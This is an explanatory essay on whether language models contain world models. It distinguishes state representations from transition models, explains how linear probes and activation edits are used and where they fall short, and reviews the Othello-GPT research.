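# Do language models have world models? The evidence, and what it means for arguments about AI danger

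## Two meanings of "world model"

In artificial intelligence research, a world model is a representation inside a machine of some environment, such as a board game, a city's streets or a kitchen with a robot in it. The phrase has no agreed definition, and two uses of it matter for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In the weaker sense, a system has a world model if its internals hold a readable record of the situation its input describes, such as where the pieces stand in a chess game. In the stronger sense, it has one if it can predict what an action would do to that situation, such as where the pieces would stand after a bishop takes a knight. People often argue about world models without saying which sense they mean. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) describes heated conversations in which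 nobody could tell what the disagreement was about.

### Language models

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. It takes in text and gives a probability for every token that could come next. Tokens are short words, fragments of longer words, and punctuation marks. Software cuts the text into tokens and turns each one into a list of numbers, and the network passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes every list, mixing in information from earlier tokens, and the last layer's output becomes the probabilities. The numbers the network computes along the way are its activations. They change with the input, whereas the weights stay fixed once training ends.

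The basic training task is next-token prediction. Developers feed the network text, compare its probabilities with the token that came next, and adjust the weights so that this token would have received a higher probability. They repeat this over trillions of tokens. Researchers have trained small networks in the same way using only lists of moves from a board game, with each move as a token. These lists contain no picture of the board and no statement of the rules, so researchers have to test whether the network's activations come to hold a record of the board.

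### States, actions and policies

The rest of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by acting in an environment and receiving rewards. The state of the environment is the set of facts that determine what can happen next. In chess, the state is the position of the pieces, whose turn it is, and a few details such as castling rights. A transition model takes a state s and an action a and gives the next state s′, but it doesn't choose the action. If chance is involved, it gives the probability of each possible next state, written p(s′ | s, a) and read "the probability of s′ given s and a". A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action based on its history and goal, and it need not predict anything. *Scaling to Adapt* (2026), a paper on world models that work from images, makes the same distinction between prediction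 and control.

Language models fit this vocabulary in more than one way, and one of them is misleading. *From Tokens to States* (Dubois, 2026) treats the text so far as the state, the next token as the action, and appending that token as the transition, which makes every language model a world model by definition. *Cognitively Inspired Energy-Based World Models* (Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar classification without actions, because the model predicts the next observation from the earlier ones. Both work as definitions. But any word processor can append a token to a text, and Dubois grants that this transition is trivial and that all the content is in the policy. The more interesting question is whether a network can predict changes in what the text describes.

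### A corridor of five squares

A toy example illustrates the differences. A piece starts on square 1 of a row of five squares, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. The move R takes it one square right, and L takes it one square left. The piece may not leave the row, so L is illegal on square 1 and R is illegal on square 5. A history is a string of moves, such as RRL, which takes the piece to 2, then 3, then back to 2. Suppose we train a network by next-token prediction on many legal histories. What might the network have inside it afterwards?

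It might have only heuristics, rules that give the right answer in many cases without computing the full state. One such rule is to reverse the last move. After an R the piece cannot be on square 1, so L is legal, and after an L it cannot be on square 5, so R is legal. A system that opens with R and then always reverses will never make an illegal move, even though nothing inside it corresponds to a square. But this rule can't determine whether a second R in a row is legal. One could add the rule that R is illegal after four Rs in a row, which is always true but doesn't cover RRLRRR, which also ends on square 5. One could keep adding rules like these for a long time. Melanie Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* gives a real example from medicine. Researchers found that a network trained to classify photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant labeled those with a ruler in them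 malignant more often, because rulers tended to appear beside malignant lesions in the training set.

The network might instead have a state representation, a pattern in its activations from which the square can be read. The pattern would stand for square 2 after both RRL and a single R, since both histories lead there. The network could compute the square by counting, because it is always 1 plus the number of Rs minus the number of Ls. If the later layers use the square, they can determine the legal moves after any history, including RRLRRR.

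A transition model instead predicts where the piece would be if it moved. Given square 2, it returns 3 for a proposed R and 1 for a proposed L, without the piece moving. In a corridor this simple, that differs little from tracking the current square, since an outsider could add the proposed move to the end of the history, run the network again and read off the new square. But the outsider would be supplying the hypothetical, and the method works only if the moves alone determine the state. If a gust of wind sometimes blew the piece back a square, counting letters would not be enough to predict where an R leads, and the system would need the probabilities p(s′ | s, a).

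Planning adds a goal and a search. Suppose the goal is square 5. With a transition model, a system can try out sequences of moves before making any. Six legal sequences of four moves start from square 1, and only RRRR ends on square 5, so the search returns RRRR. If the goal changes to square 3, a search with the same transition model returns RR. But a system can have a transition model and not search with it. A system can also reach the goal without planning, as the policy "always R" does when the goal is square 5. The policy "R if the goal has a higher number than the current square, L if it has a lower one" reaches any square, using a state representation but no prediction. An observer who only watched the piece move could not tell this policy from a planner.

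### How one term came to cover both

The stronger meaning came first. In 1943 the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an organism might carry in its head a small-scale model of the outside world and of its own possible actions. As Quanta Magazine's *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* recounts, Craik thought this would let the organism try out alternatives and pick the best before acting. He compared it to engineers testing a model of the *Queen Mary* in a tank because that was cheaper and more convenient than using the liner itself.

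Early AI researchers built such models by hand. SHRDLU, a program of the late 1960s, answered questions about a table of toy blocks, but the approach did not scale to messier settings. By the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had abandoned the approach, declaring that "the world is its own best model". Learned models replaced handmade ones. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, traces the modern version to Richard Sutton's Dyna system of 1990, which learned a model from experience and used it to plan.

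The phrase caught on much later. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, built a video-game agent from three parts. The first compressed each frame into a short list of numbers, z. The second was a network with a memory, h, which predicted the next list from the current one and the action: P(z_next | a, z, h). This is a transition model in compressed form. The third, a controller with only 867 adjustable numbers, chose the action. They trained the first two parts on 10,000 runs of a car-racing game in which the agent acted at random, and neither part received any information about the score. A controller that received only the compressed frames averaged 632 points over 100 trials and wobbled on sharp corners. When it also received the memory network's activations, it averaged 906, above the 900 points at which the game counts as solved. In a second experiment, where the agent had to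 dodge fireballs, they trained the controller entirely inside the learned simulator and then moved it to the real game.

The agent did not search for a sequence of moves in either experiment. The controller simply reacted to the memory network's activations, so even the work that made the phrase "world model" popular used a transition model without planning when choosing actions. The phrase was arguably a step backwards. Gu (2026), in slides for a Stanford course, quotes the computer vision researcher Jitendra Malik, who prefers "dynamics model", a term control theorists had been using since 1960, and blames the newer phrase for the present confusion.

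Yann LeCun has done the most to make the stronger sense central to the argument about language models. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes the six-module design for an intelligent machine that he proposed that year, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist. The world model in that design fills in facts about the current state that the sensors have missed and predicts future states, including those that would follow from a proposed sequence of actions. Another module, the actor, looks for the sequence with the lowest predicted cost and carries out its first step. So LeCun's version includes a state estimate but also needs the transition model.

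He gave a compact definition in a lecture at Brown University on April 1, 2026. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he called a world model a predictive system that takes the current state of the world and an action one imagines taking, and predicts the state that would result. The blog post *world models* (2026) gives a formula based on a notation that LeCun published in 2024:

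h = Enc(x), s′ = Pred(h, s, a, z)

Here x is the latest observation, h is the compact description that Enc makes from it, s is the system's existing estimate of the state, and a is the proposed action. The variable z stands for whatever the system cannot know in advance, so different values of z give different plausible next states. In the corridor without wind, z has no effect. In *World Models*, the slides for the Brown lecture, LeCun (2026) adds that the prediction should leave out irrelevant detail, and that a system that only generates video does not qualify as a world model.

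LeCun left Meta in late 2025 after about twelve years as its chief AI scientist, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). He is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, a startup that has raised over $1 billion to build world models of this kind, so he has a commercial stake in the claim that language models lack them.

Meanwhile, researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, had borrowed the phrase for something more modest, a network's representation of the current state of the world. Li and colleagues say that a network need not be able to simulate the results of actions, as long as it represents the current state in some non-trivial way. Much of their paper sets out formal criteria for "non-trivial". They give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose camera captures a whole living room, while the network's activations hold the robot's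 position on a simple floor plan. They also refuse to infer a world model from good performance. A program could predict every next position in tic-tac-toe from a stored table of move sequences, and they see no point in saying that such a program has a model of the game.

So neither sense is quite a stronger version of the other. An interpretability researcher looks for a readable state inside the network, while a reinforcement learning researcher checks whether the network's predictions are accurate. Li and colleagues point out that, under their definition, a network like Ha and Schmidhuber's need not contain a world model, even though it is the standard example under the other definition.

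The stronger sense also requires more than prediction. Mitchell describes a scale from Jacob Andreas of MIT, illustrated with the solar system. A map shows where the planets are. An orrery, a clockwork model with moving planets, also shows where they will be next month. Neither can show how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five percent heavier. That takes a simulator with the causes built in. A network that continues a familiar sequence correctly may be doing only what an orrery does, whereas a world model in the stronger sense can also be used to work out what would happen if somebody intervened.

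### Why the dispute matters

In his Brown slides, LeCun grants that AI systems write code and win the International Mathematical Olympiad. He objects to how agents built on language models choose what to do. He describes them as mapping a state straight to an action, with no way to imagine the action's effects. In the terms used here, he is saying that they have a policy but no transition model, and so cannot plan. Dubois answers with a network trained on moves from the board game Othello, whose activations encode the whole board, and with Meta's language model Llama-2, whose activations encode places and dates. These examples are good evidence against the view that a language model represents only tokens, but they do not answer LeCun's objection, because a board position is a state and he was asking for a transition model. Dubois in fact agrees that planning with an action-conditioned world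 model is beyond current language models. Whether they can plan matters for safety because a familiar argument for danger from AI assumes a system that can find its own route to a goal. However, LeCun told his audience at Brown that a system that acts without predicting the consequences might be dangerous too.

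## What a probe can and cannot show

Dubois's two examples, the Othello board and the places and dates in Llama-2, both come from probes. A probe is a small separate model that researchers train to read a chosen fact from a network's activations. If the probe works, the activations hold the fact in a form the probe can read. This is weaker evidence for a world model than it sounds, because the fact may have been just as easy to read from the network's input, and the network may never use it.

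### Fitting and scoring a linear probe

Suppose we want to know whether the activations of the corridor network hold the piece's square. We run n histories through the network and record the activations at one layer after the last move of each. This gives a table Z with a row for each history and a column for each activation, plus a list T of the true squares. A linear probe predicts the square by multiplying each activation by a weight and adding up the results. (An extra column of ones lets it add a constant.) Ridge regression, a standard way to choose the weights B, makes this quantity as small as possible:

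‖T − ZB‖² + λ‖B‖²

The first term is the total squared error. The second penalizes large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to fit accidents of the sample, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The best weights have an exact formula:

B = (ZᵀZ + λI)⁻¹ZᵀT

Here Zᵀ is Z with its rows and columns swapped, and I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) used this method to look for latitudes and longitudes in Llama-2's activations.

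Researchers score a probe on examples left out of its training. The usual score is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that does no better than always guessing the average. Gurnee and Tegmark also report a rank correlation, which measures only how well the order of the predictions matches the true order, and a "proximity error". For a given city, this is the share of places whose predicted positions are closer to the city's true position than the city's own predicted position is. They added it because an error of 500 kilometers matters much more on the East Coast of the United States than in Siberia.

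A good score on unseen examples can still mislead. Gurnee and Tegmark imagine a network with a separate signal for each country, which switches on for any place in that country. A probe could give each signal a weight equal to the latitude of the country's middle, and so predict that latitude for every city there. It would score well even though the network represented only which country each place is in, because the probe would have learned the latitudes from its training labels. One check is to leave whole countries out of the probe's training data, so it can't learn where they are.

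### The definition in symbols

Li and colleagues build their definition of a world model around the probe. They write W for the world and α for the process of observation that turns a world state into an input. The network computes an output from that input, and they cut it in two at some layer. The first part, f₁, turns the input into activations Z, and the second part, f₂, turns the activations into the output. M is a simplified description of the world, such as the number of the square. A function φ gives the description that is true of each world state, and g is the probe. The network contains the world model M if, for every world state w,

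φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w)))

In the corridor example, φ takes the row and returns the square. To compute the right-hand side, we write down the history, run the network up to the chosen layer, and apply the probe. If the two sides agree, at least closely, the activations encode the square.

Both φ and g must belong to classes of simple functions that the researcher fixes in advance. For g, this is usually the class of linear functions. Without a restriction on g, the definition would be empty, because one could choose any function and call its output M. A very complicated g would also leave it unclear whether the network or the probe had computed the result. Simplicity is harder to define for φ, since nobody has a mathematical description of most of the world, so Li and colleagues also allow functions that a person can understand and apply by hand.

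Their main example is a network that researchers trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the review was positive or negative. Here W contains the reviewers and their feelings, M is the sentiment, φ is a human labeler's judgment, and g reads that neuron's value.

The equation contains no actions, which Li and colleagues leave to future work. A network could therefore satisfy it and pass all their further tests without having a transition model.

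### Was the state already in the input?

The square in the corridor can be found by counting moves. After R, R, L, R, it is 1 + 3 − 1 = 3. If we write each R as +1 and each L as −1, this count is a linear function of the raw input, so a linear probe on the list of moves would find the square as well as one on the activations. The success of the probe on the activations therefore shows nothing about what the network has learned. Li and colleagues call a world model *learned* only if no equally simple function of the input gives the same reading as the probe. The square in the corridor fails this test, although the network may still be counting its moves and using the result.

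The probe becomes informative if the rules change so that a move into a wall is legal and leaves the piece where it is. Starting from square 1, LL ends on 1, LR on 2, RL on 1 and RR on 3. Any linear function of the two moves would give the same total for LL and RR as for LR and RL, since each pair contains the same moves in the same positions. The actual totals are 4 and 3, so no linear function of the moves gives the square. If a linear probe can read the square from the activations, the network has done some of the computation.

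With real data it is much harder to tell what the input already contains. Li and colleagues give the example of word co-occurrence, which is how often each word appears near each other word in a body of text. Simple linear summaries of these counts already capture gender distinctions and the relation between countries and their capitals, without a neural network. They conclude that more work would be needed before the map coordinates Gurnee and Tegmark found in Llama-2 counted as a learned world model. The warning seems right, but a language model's input is a short text, not a table of counts, so the network must at least have absorbed the counts from its training data. It is still unclear whether the network did more than that.

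Their other example is a theorem that Floris Takens published in the early 1980s. It concerns a system with n changing quantities, of which we can observe only one number at each step. Takens showed that, under mild conditions, 2n + 1 successive observations are enough to reconstruct the system's full state, up to a smooth change of coordinates. A pendulum's state consists of its angle and its speed, and the difference between successive angles gives the speed. So a network trained to predict the next angle might contain the pendulum's full state merely because it has kept the last few angles.

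These examples illustrate a general limit. *Before the Choice* (2026) points out that the input to a deterministic network constrains all the activations that follow, so the activations can't contain information that was absent from the input. A probe can only show that the network has made information in the input more accessible.

### Comparisons with untrained networks and random labels

Running the same probe on an untrained network is one way to check whether training produced that form. Li and colleagues suggest a version of this, with a random function in place of f₁. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, show why this check matters. A network with random weights mixes its inputs in many arbitrary ways, and if it is wide enough, some weighted sum of those mixtures will approximate almost any smooth function of the input.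 In their simulation, a linear probe recovered two hidden numbers almost perfectly from an untrained network about 100 units wide.

They then tested DINOv3, a trained image network, on computer-drawn scenes of people and animals. A linear probe read the figures' positions with an R² of 0.88. On the same network with random weights, the probe scored 0.33, or 0.66 once they tuned the penalty λ for that network. Training clearly improved the score, but the probe could reach most of the 0.88 without it. They also ran the regression in reverse, predicting the activations from the positions. The positions explained 18 percent of the variation in the trained network's activations and 2 percent in the random network's. So even though the positions were easy to read from the trained network, they accounted for a small part of the variation in its activations. These proportions may well differ in language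 models.

Another check tests the probe itself. A sufficiently flexible probe can learn almost any task from activations that preserve the input, so a high score may reflect what the probe has memorized. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this by training probes to identify parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they randomly assigned each word one of 45 tags and kept that tag for every occurrence of the word. This control task has no linguistic content, so a probe can only succeed at it by memorizing which word has which tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

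| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The more flexible probe scored a tenth of a point higher than the linear probe on the real task and more than 21 points higher on the random one, which is a good reason to keep probes simple. But even the linear probe memorized a great deal, so using a linear probe does not by itself rule out memorization.

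Selectivity also has problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike language, because a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but always gets the same random tag in the task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task fell substantially when the probe read from a random network instead of a trained one. If the control score measured only the probe's capacity to memorize, it should have stayed the same. The score also depends on how easily the probe can identify each word.

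### Was the state already in the output?

Li and colleagues also exclude states that the task itself forces the network to represent. If researchers train a network to label reviews as positive or negative, it's no surprise to find sentiment in the activations. They call a world model *emergent* if no equally simple function of the output could recover it. (Other researchers use "emergent" for abilities that appear suddenly during training, which is a different idea.)

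The original corridor passes this test. Suppose every legal move from a square is equally likely in the training histories. A perfectly trained network then gives R a probability of 1 on square 1, one half on squares 2, 3 and 4, and zero on square 5, so you can't tell the three middle squares apart from its output. The square in the corridor is therefore emergent but not learned, and a probe that found it would still be uninformative.

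### Testing whether the network uses the state

A successful probe does not show that the network uses the information the probe reads. Later layers might use some activations while the probe reads the state from others. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. Someone with the right equipment might work out the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word.

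*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined cases where a language model had picked the wrong answer from a set of candidates. In one condition, a linear probe on the last layer still recovered the right answer 73.9 percent of the time, 37 times the chance rate.

To find out whether a network uses a piece of information, researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes as expected. The simplest method is ablation, which switches off some of the activations. Ablation is crude, because networks usually spread a fact over many neurons that also carry other facts. Iterative nullspace projection is more targeted. Researchers train a linear probe, remove the direction it relies on from the activations, and repeat the process until linear probes can no longer find the fact. If the network then does worse at its task, it was probably using the fact.

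In activation patching, researchers run a model on "The capital of France is" and save its activations. They then run it on "The capital of Germany is" but replace one component's activations with the saved ones. If the output is now "Paris", that component carries information the model uses to answer.

A probe also makes it possible to edit the state directly. Take a network trained on the original corridor, and suppose that a linear probe with weights b reads square 5 from its activations z. To make the probe read 3 with the smallest possible change, we add a multiple of b:

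z′ = z + (3 − 5) b / ‖b‖²

We then run the rest of the network on z′. On square 5 only L is legal. If the network uses the square to work out the legal moves, it should now give R a probability of about one half, even though the piece is still at the wall according to the move history. If it relies on heuristics about the recent moves, the edit should make little difference. Unlike the probe's success, this test is informative even in the corridor.

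Li and colleagues call a world model *causal* if it determines some aspect of the output that varies. The network wrote negative reviews when researchers held its sentiment neuron at zero and positive ones when they held it at one. The neuron does not determine the next character, so this world model is causal but incomplete. A *causally complete* world model would determine the entire output. Li and colleagues think this is possible for small synthetic tasks but unlikely for ChatGPT.

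They add the term *local* for a world model that works only in a limited range of situations. Their example is a language model fine-tuned on descriptions of actions in a narrow setting. Its activations tracked the state of that setting, but there was no evidence that the model used the same representation when processing other text. They suspect that local models are the most we can expect to find in a general-purpose system. If so, a successful experiment in one domain is only weak evidence about other domains.

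The results of interventions also need interpretation. A failed edit does not prove that the network doesn't use the state, because the network may contain other copies of it. Li and colleagues explain that in their Othello experiments, editing one layer worked less well than editing several because later layers could still use unedited information from earlier moves. A successful edit does not prove that the network normally uses the state either, because the edit may have changed the output by pushing the activations into a pattern that no real input would produce.

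Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) ran a more careful test in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They took a probe that reads truth and falsehood in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and broke the model's activations down into 16,384 features, each a direction that tends to carry one recognizable piece of information. They ranked the features once by how closely they matched the probe's weights, and again by how strongly they affected the model's "True" or "False" answer. The top 100 features in each ranking had only 12 in common. Removing features that were on both lists flipped between 13 and 27 percent of the answers. Removing an equal number that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 percent, and removing random features flipped 1 percent. The model kept giving valid answers, so the edits had not just broken it. The probe did pick up something the model uses, since 12 shared features is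 far more than chance would give, but its weights alone could not show which features the model uses.

### Whether representing a state amounts to understanding

Gupta and Pruthi (2026) argue in *Beyond World Models* that passing all of these tests would not show that a network understands the situation it represents. Their argument also covers world models in the stronger sense, because by their definition a world model tracks objects, their states, and the rules by which those states change.

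Their most striking example comes from Douglas Hofstadter, who imagined a computer built from spring-loaded dominoes that tests whether a number is prime. To test 641, one stands 641 dominoes in the input row and tips the first. If the machine finds a divisor, a wave of falling dominoes runs down one stretch. The dominoes in that stretch never fall, because 641 is prime. A perfect simulation of the dominoes would show that none of their neighbors fell either, which is true but unhelpful as an explanation.

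Gupta and Pruthi make a similar point about mathematical proofs. A reader can check that every step of a proof is valid without seeing why the steps come in that order, and Henri Poincaré observed that most people would not call this understanding. They also follow Karl Popper, who held that picturing electrons jumping between fixed orbits is not enough to understand Niels Bohr's model of the atom. One must also know that Bohr was trying to explain why atoms emit light only at certain sharp frequencies.

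An obvious reply is that the state could include the fact that 641 is prime. Gupta and Pruthi answer that if states can contain anything, no failure could count against the theory, and that this amounts to putting the understanding into the states by hand. Their objection is fair against loose talk about world models, but it applies less to Li and colleagues' criteria, which require a researcher to say in advance that M is "prime or not prime" and which probes are allowed. The experiment can then fail. The probe might do no better on the activations than on the raw input, or editing the activations to change the probe's reading might not change which dominoes the network predicts will fall. The proof and the atom are harder cases. It's not clear, for example, what one would probe for to find out whether a network understands why a step belongs in a proof.

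Li and colleagues' paper is compatible with Gupta and Pruthi's. Li and colleagues call the question of whether a network "understands" its input a recipe for misunderstandings, and they offer a minimal definition that experiments can test, without claiming that it defines understanding. Gupta and Pruthi argue only that having a world model is not enough for understanding, which leaves open whether AI systems can understand things.

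In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, the philosophers Millière and Buckner (2026) require that a representation carry information about something, that the system use this information, and that the representation can be wrong. Interventions can help test the last condition. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. If a probe reads "plural" from the model's activations, and changing them so that it reads "singular" corrects the verb, then the model had probably misrepresented the subject. But Millière and Buckner think one also needs a theory of what the activations are supposed to represent, for example one based on what training selected them to do. They also mention two stricter demands one could make of a world model: that it be coherent across the whole domain, and that the system be able to run it "offline" to simulate possible futures, which returns to the stronger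 sense of the term.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, divide understanding into levels. They count representing the state of the world as a kind of understanding, above having concepts and below grasping the principle that connects many facts. They add that a network can use mechanisms from several levels at once, alongside plain heuristics. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, sets a deliberately undemanding standard for understanding. It requires an internal model that tracks real regularities, has a stable connection to its target, and supports reliable predictions. Freeborn thinks neural networks often meet this standard, but in a fragmented way, with many locally reliable pieces rather than a few general principles.

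Freeborn does not extend this conclusion to large language models. We would first have to ask whether they understand language, and then whether that gives them any understanding of the world. These questions require different evidence. Board games are easier to study because everyone agrees on what the state of the game is.

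## Board positions in networks trained on lists of moves

Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. It begins with two black and two white discs in the center, and Black moves first. Each move must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change color. For example, Black can open on C5, which traps the white disc on D5 between C5 and a black disc on E5. D5 turns black, but the record of the game contains only "C5". The disc on D5 may change color many times, but no record lists a move there because the center squares are full from the start. Working out the position would therefore help a network predict legal moves from the record alone, though heuristics might also be enough.

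### Training on move lists

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained such a network, called Othello-GPT. It has eight layers, about 25 million weights and 60 possible tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. They trained one version on 20 million games in which a program picked legal moves at random, and another on most of a collection of about 140,000 human championship games. Three of the six researchers, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, later wrote the 2025 definition of a world model.

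On games it had not seen, the version trained on random games ranked an illegal move first 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 5.17 percent for the championship version and 93.29 percent for an untrained network. Memorization can't explain the low rate, because a version trained without any games that open with C5, one of the four possible openings, still had an error rate of 0.02 percent.

A low error rate is weak evidence that a network represents the board, though, because its top-ranked move only has to be one of several legal ones. The corridor system that always reverses its last move also makes no errors on this measure. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) used a stricter measure, the total probability that Othello-GPT puts on illegal moves. That probability rose as the game went on but stayed fairly low, reaching 7.1 percent at move 58.

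### Reading the board and changing it

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong 47 percent of the time. On the network trained on random games, a linear probe had an error rate of at least 20.4 percent at every layer, not much better than the 26.7 percent on an untrained network. A probe with one hidden layer did far better, with an error rate of 1.7 percent at the network's seventh layer, against 26.2 percent on an untrained network. On the network trained on championship games, its error rate was at least 9.4 percent at every layer.

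Since this probe was not linear, it may have computed the board position itself rather than reading it from the network, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions. The same kind of probe did poorly on the untrained network, so this one probably did not compute the whole position, but it may have computed part of it.

The more important experiment was to edit the board. Suppose the probe reads a white disc on E6. Li and colleagues changed the activations in small steps, each in the direction that moved the probe's reading toward black:

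x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

Here x is the list of activations at the latest move, L measures how far the probe's reading is from the desired board, and α sets the size of the step. They edited the fourth layer and every layer after it. In one game they show, the sixth layer restored the disc's original color after an edit at the fifth layer alone.

If the changed board has N legal moves, the network's N most probable moves should be exactly those. Each illegal move among the N counted as an error, as did each legal move missing from them. Over 1,000 cases, the unedited network averaged 2.68 errors against the changed board, and editing cut this to 0.12. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could reach the changed board, and editing cut the average from 2.59 to 0.06.

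I think the impossible boards are the best evidence in the paper. The network cannot have learned the legal moves on these boards by memorizing similar games, because there are none. The edit also cannot have merely disrupted the network, because a disrupted network would be unlikely to list the right moves for a board it had never encountered.

They also flipped each square in turn to see how much the change affected a given prediction. In the version trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost always the ones that made the move legal. In the version trained on championship games, many others mattered too, which makes sense because a strong player's choice depends on more than legality.

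### Mine and yours instead of black and white

The linear probe failed because it was trained to classify discs as black or white, while the network represents them by whether they belong to the player about to move. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabeled each disc as "mine" if it belonged to that player and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. With these labels, the linear probe's best accuracy rose from 75.0 to 99.6 percent, slightly above the 98.7 percent of the non-linear probe for black and white.

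A little algebra explains the difference. Let m be 1 for a disc that is mine, −1 for one that is yours and 0 for an empty square. Let p be 1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. The color of the disc, c, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is then

c = p × m

A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product of p and m if the activations hold both, but a linear probe cannot, for the same reason that no linear function of the moves gave the square in the corridor with walls. This explanation also fits the 75 percent accuracy that Nanda and colleagues observed for linear probes. About 53 percent of squares are empty, so a probe that recognized every empty square and guessed the color of every disc would be right about 76 percent of the time.

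The relative labels suit the task because the rule for a legal move, stated in terms of mine and yours, is the same for both players. A person watching the game would think in terms of black and white pieces, as the first team of researchers did. A failed probe may therefore mean only that the researcher chose the wrong description of the state.

Because the code is linear, Nanda and colleagues could edit the board by addition. To turn a disc from "yours" to "mine", they added a multiple of the "mine" direction to the activations at every layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors, about as few as the earlier method. They also erased discs by adding the "empty" direction, which cut the errors from 2.73 to 0.02.

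The researchers also traced part of the computation. Attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, pass along which squares players have used. After the first set of heads, a probe could tell empty squares from full ones 98.9 percent of the time. This is easy to work out, since a square is full if and only if it appears in the move list or is one of the four in the center. Other heads attend only to every second move, which separates one player's moves from the other's. Working out which pieces have been flipped is harder, and most of what the network has learned must concern that task.

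The activations also hold a linear record of which discs the latest move flipped. Subtracting that record for one disc changed the predicted moves roughly as if the disc had not flipped, with errors falling from 1.686 to 0.486. Cao and colleagues found that linear probes can separate legal moves from three kinds of illegal ones: moves to an occupied square, moves that trap nothing, and moves that only the other player could make. A score that requires no trained probe, based on how far the activations shift from one move to the next, ranked an illegal move above a legal one about 68 percent of the time, against 50 percent by chance. They did not test whether the network uses this information. These results are closer to evidence of a transition model than a record of the board alone would be, but they concern moves already in the list, not moves a player might make.

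Even in Othello, the network seems to use heuristics alongside its representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues expected it to compute the board in earlier layers and the legal moves in later ones. But from about move 30 on, it increasingly often computed the right legal moves before the right board. Most empty squares are legal moves late in the game, so a simpler check may be enough, such as whether the opponent's discs surround an empty square. The probe is also less accurate in these positions. The network still seems to use its board representation late in the game, since edits to it still worked, cutting errors from 1.988 to 0.112.

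### Smaller networks and other designs

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, also found that the network linearly encodes pieces as "mine" or "yours". They trained smaller versions, down to one layer with one attention head. Even the smallest chose a legal move about 95 percent of the time, and a linear probe could recover much of the board from its activations.

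But editing the board in the one-layer networks had little effect on their moves, so these networks weren't using the board even though a probe could read it. A network with four layers and one head did use its board, much as the eight-layer network did. In the eight-layer network, edits had the most effect in the middle layers and almost none in the last two, even though the probe was most accurate there. The network had presumably already computed its moves by then.

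Learning a board may not depend on one particular model design. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven families of language models on Othello, including GPT-2, T5, Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. When trained on the full set of random games, every model ranked an illegal move first less than 0.1 percent of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, between 2.8 and 6.2 percent of the results were wrong. Pretraining on ordinary text often made them worse at Othello when they had few games to learn from.

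To compare what the models had learned, they looked for a linear map from one model's activations to another's. On random games, the mapped activations had an average similarity of 73 to 97 percent. They consider this stronger evidence for a world model than the probes. I doubt that it is, because they made the comparison with models trained on only 20,000 games, which ranked an illegal move first between 27 and 38 percent of the time. Models that play this badly can hardly share an accurate representation of the board, so the similarity probably reflects simpler things, such as the number of moves played. They also did no editing experiments. Their results do show that many model designs can learn to play legally.

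### A board computed by many local rules

A person would work out the position by replaying the game and flipping discs after each move. Othello-GPT can't replay the game one move per layer, because a game has up to 60 moves and the network has only eight layers. It also can't carry the finished board forward from one move to the next, because a layer processing the current move can use only what earlier layers computed for previous moves, and the finished boards appear in layers too late to be of use.

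*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024) found that the network uses many small rules, each covering a few squares. One neuron in an early layer implements roughly this rule: if the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, shift B4, C4 and D4 toward "yours". The rule can be wrong because it ignores who owns the discs on B4 and C4. When it is wrong, the network takes longer to reach the right colors, but other rules eventually correct the mistake.

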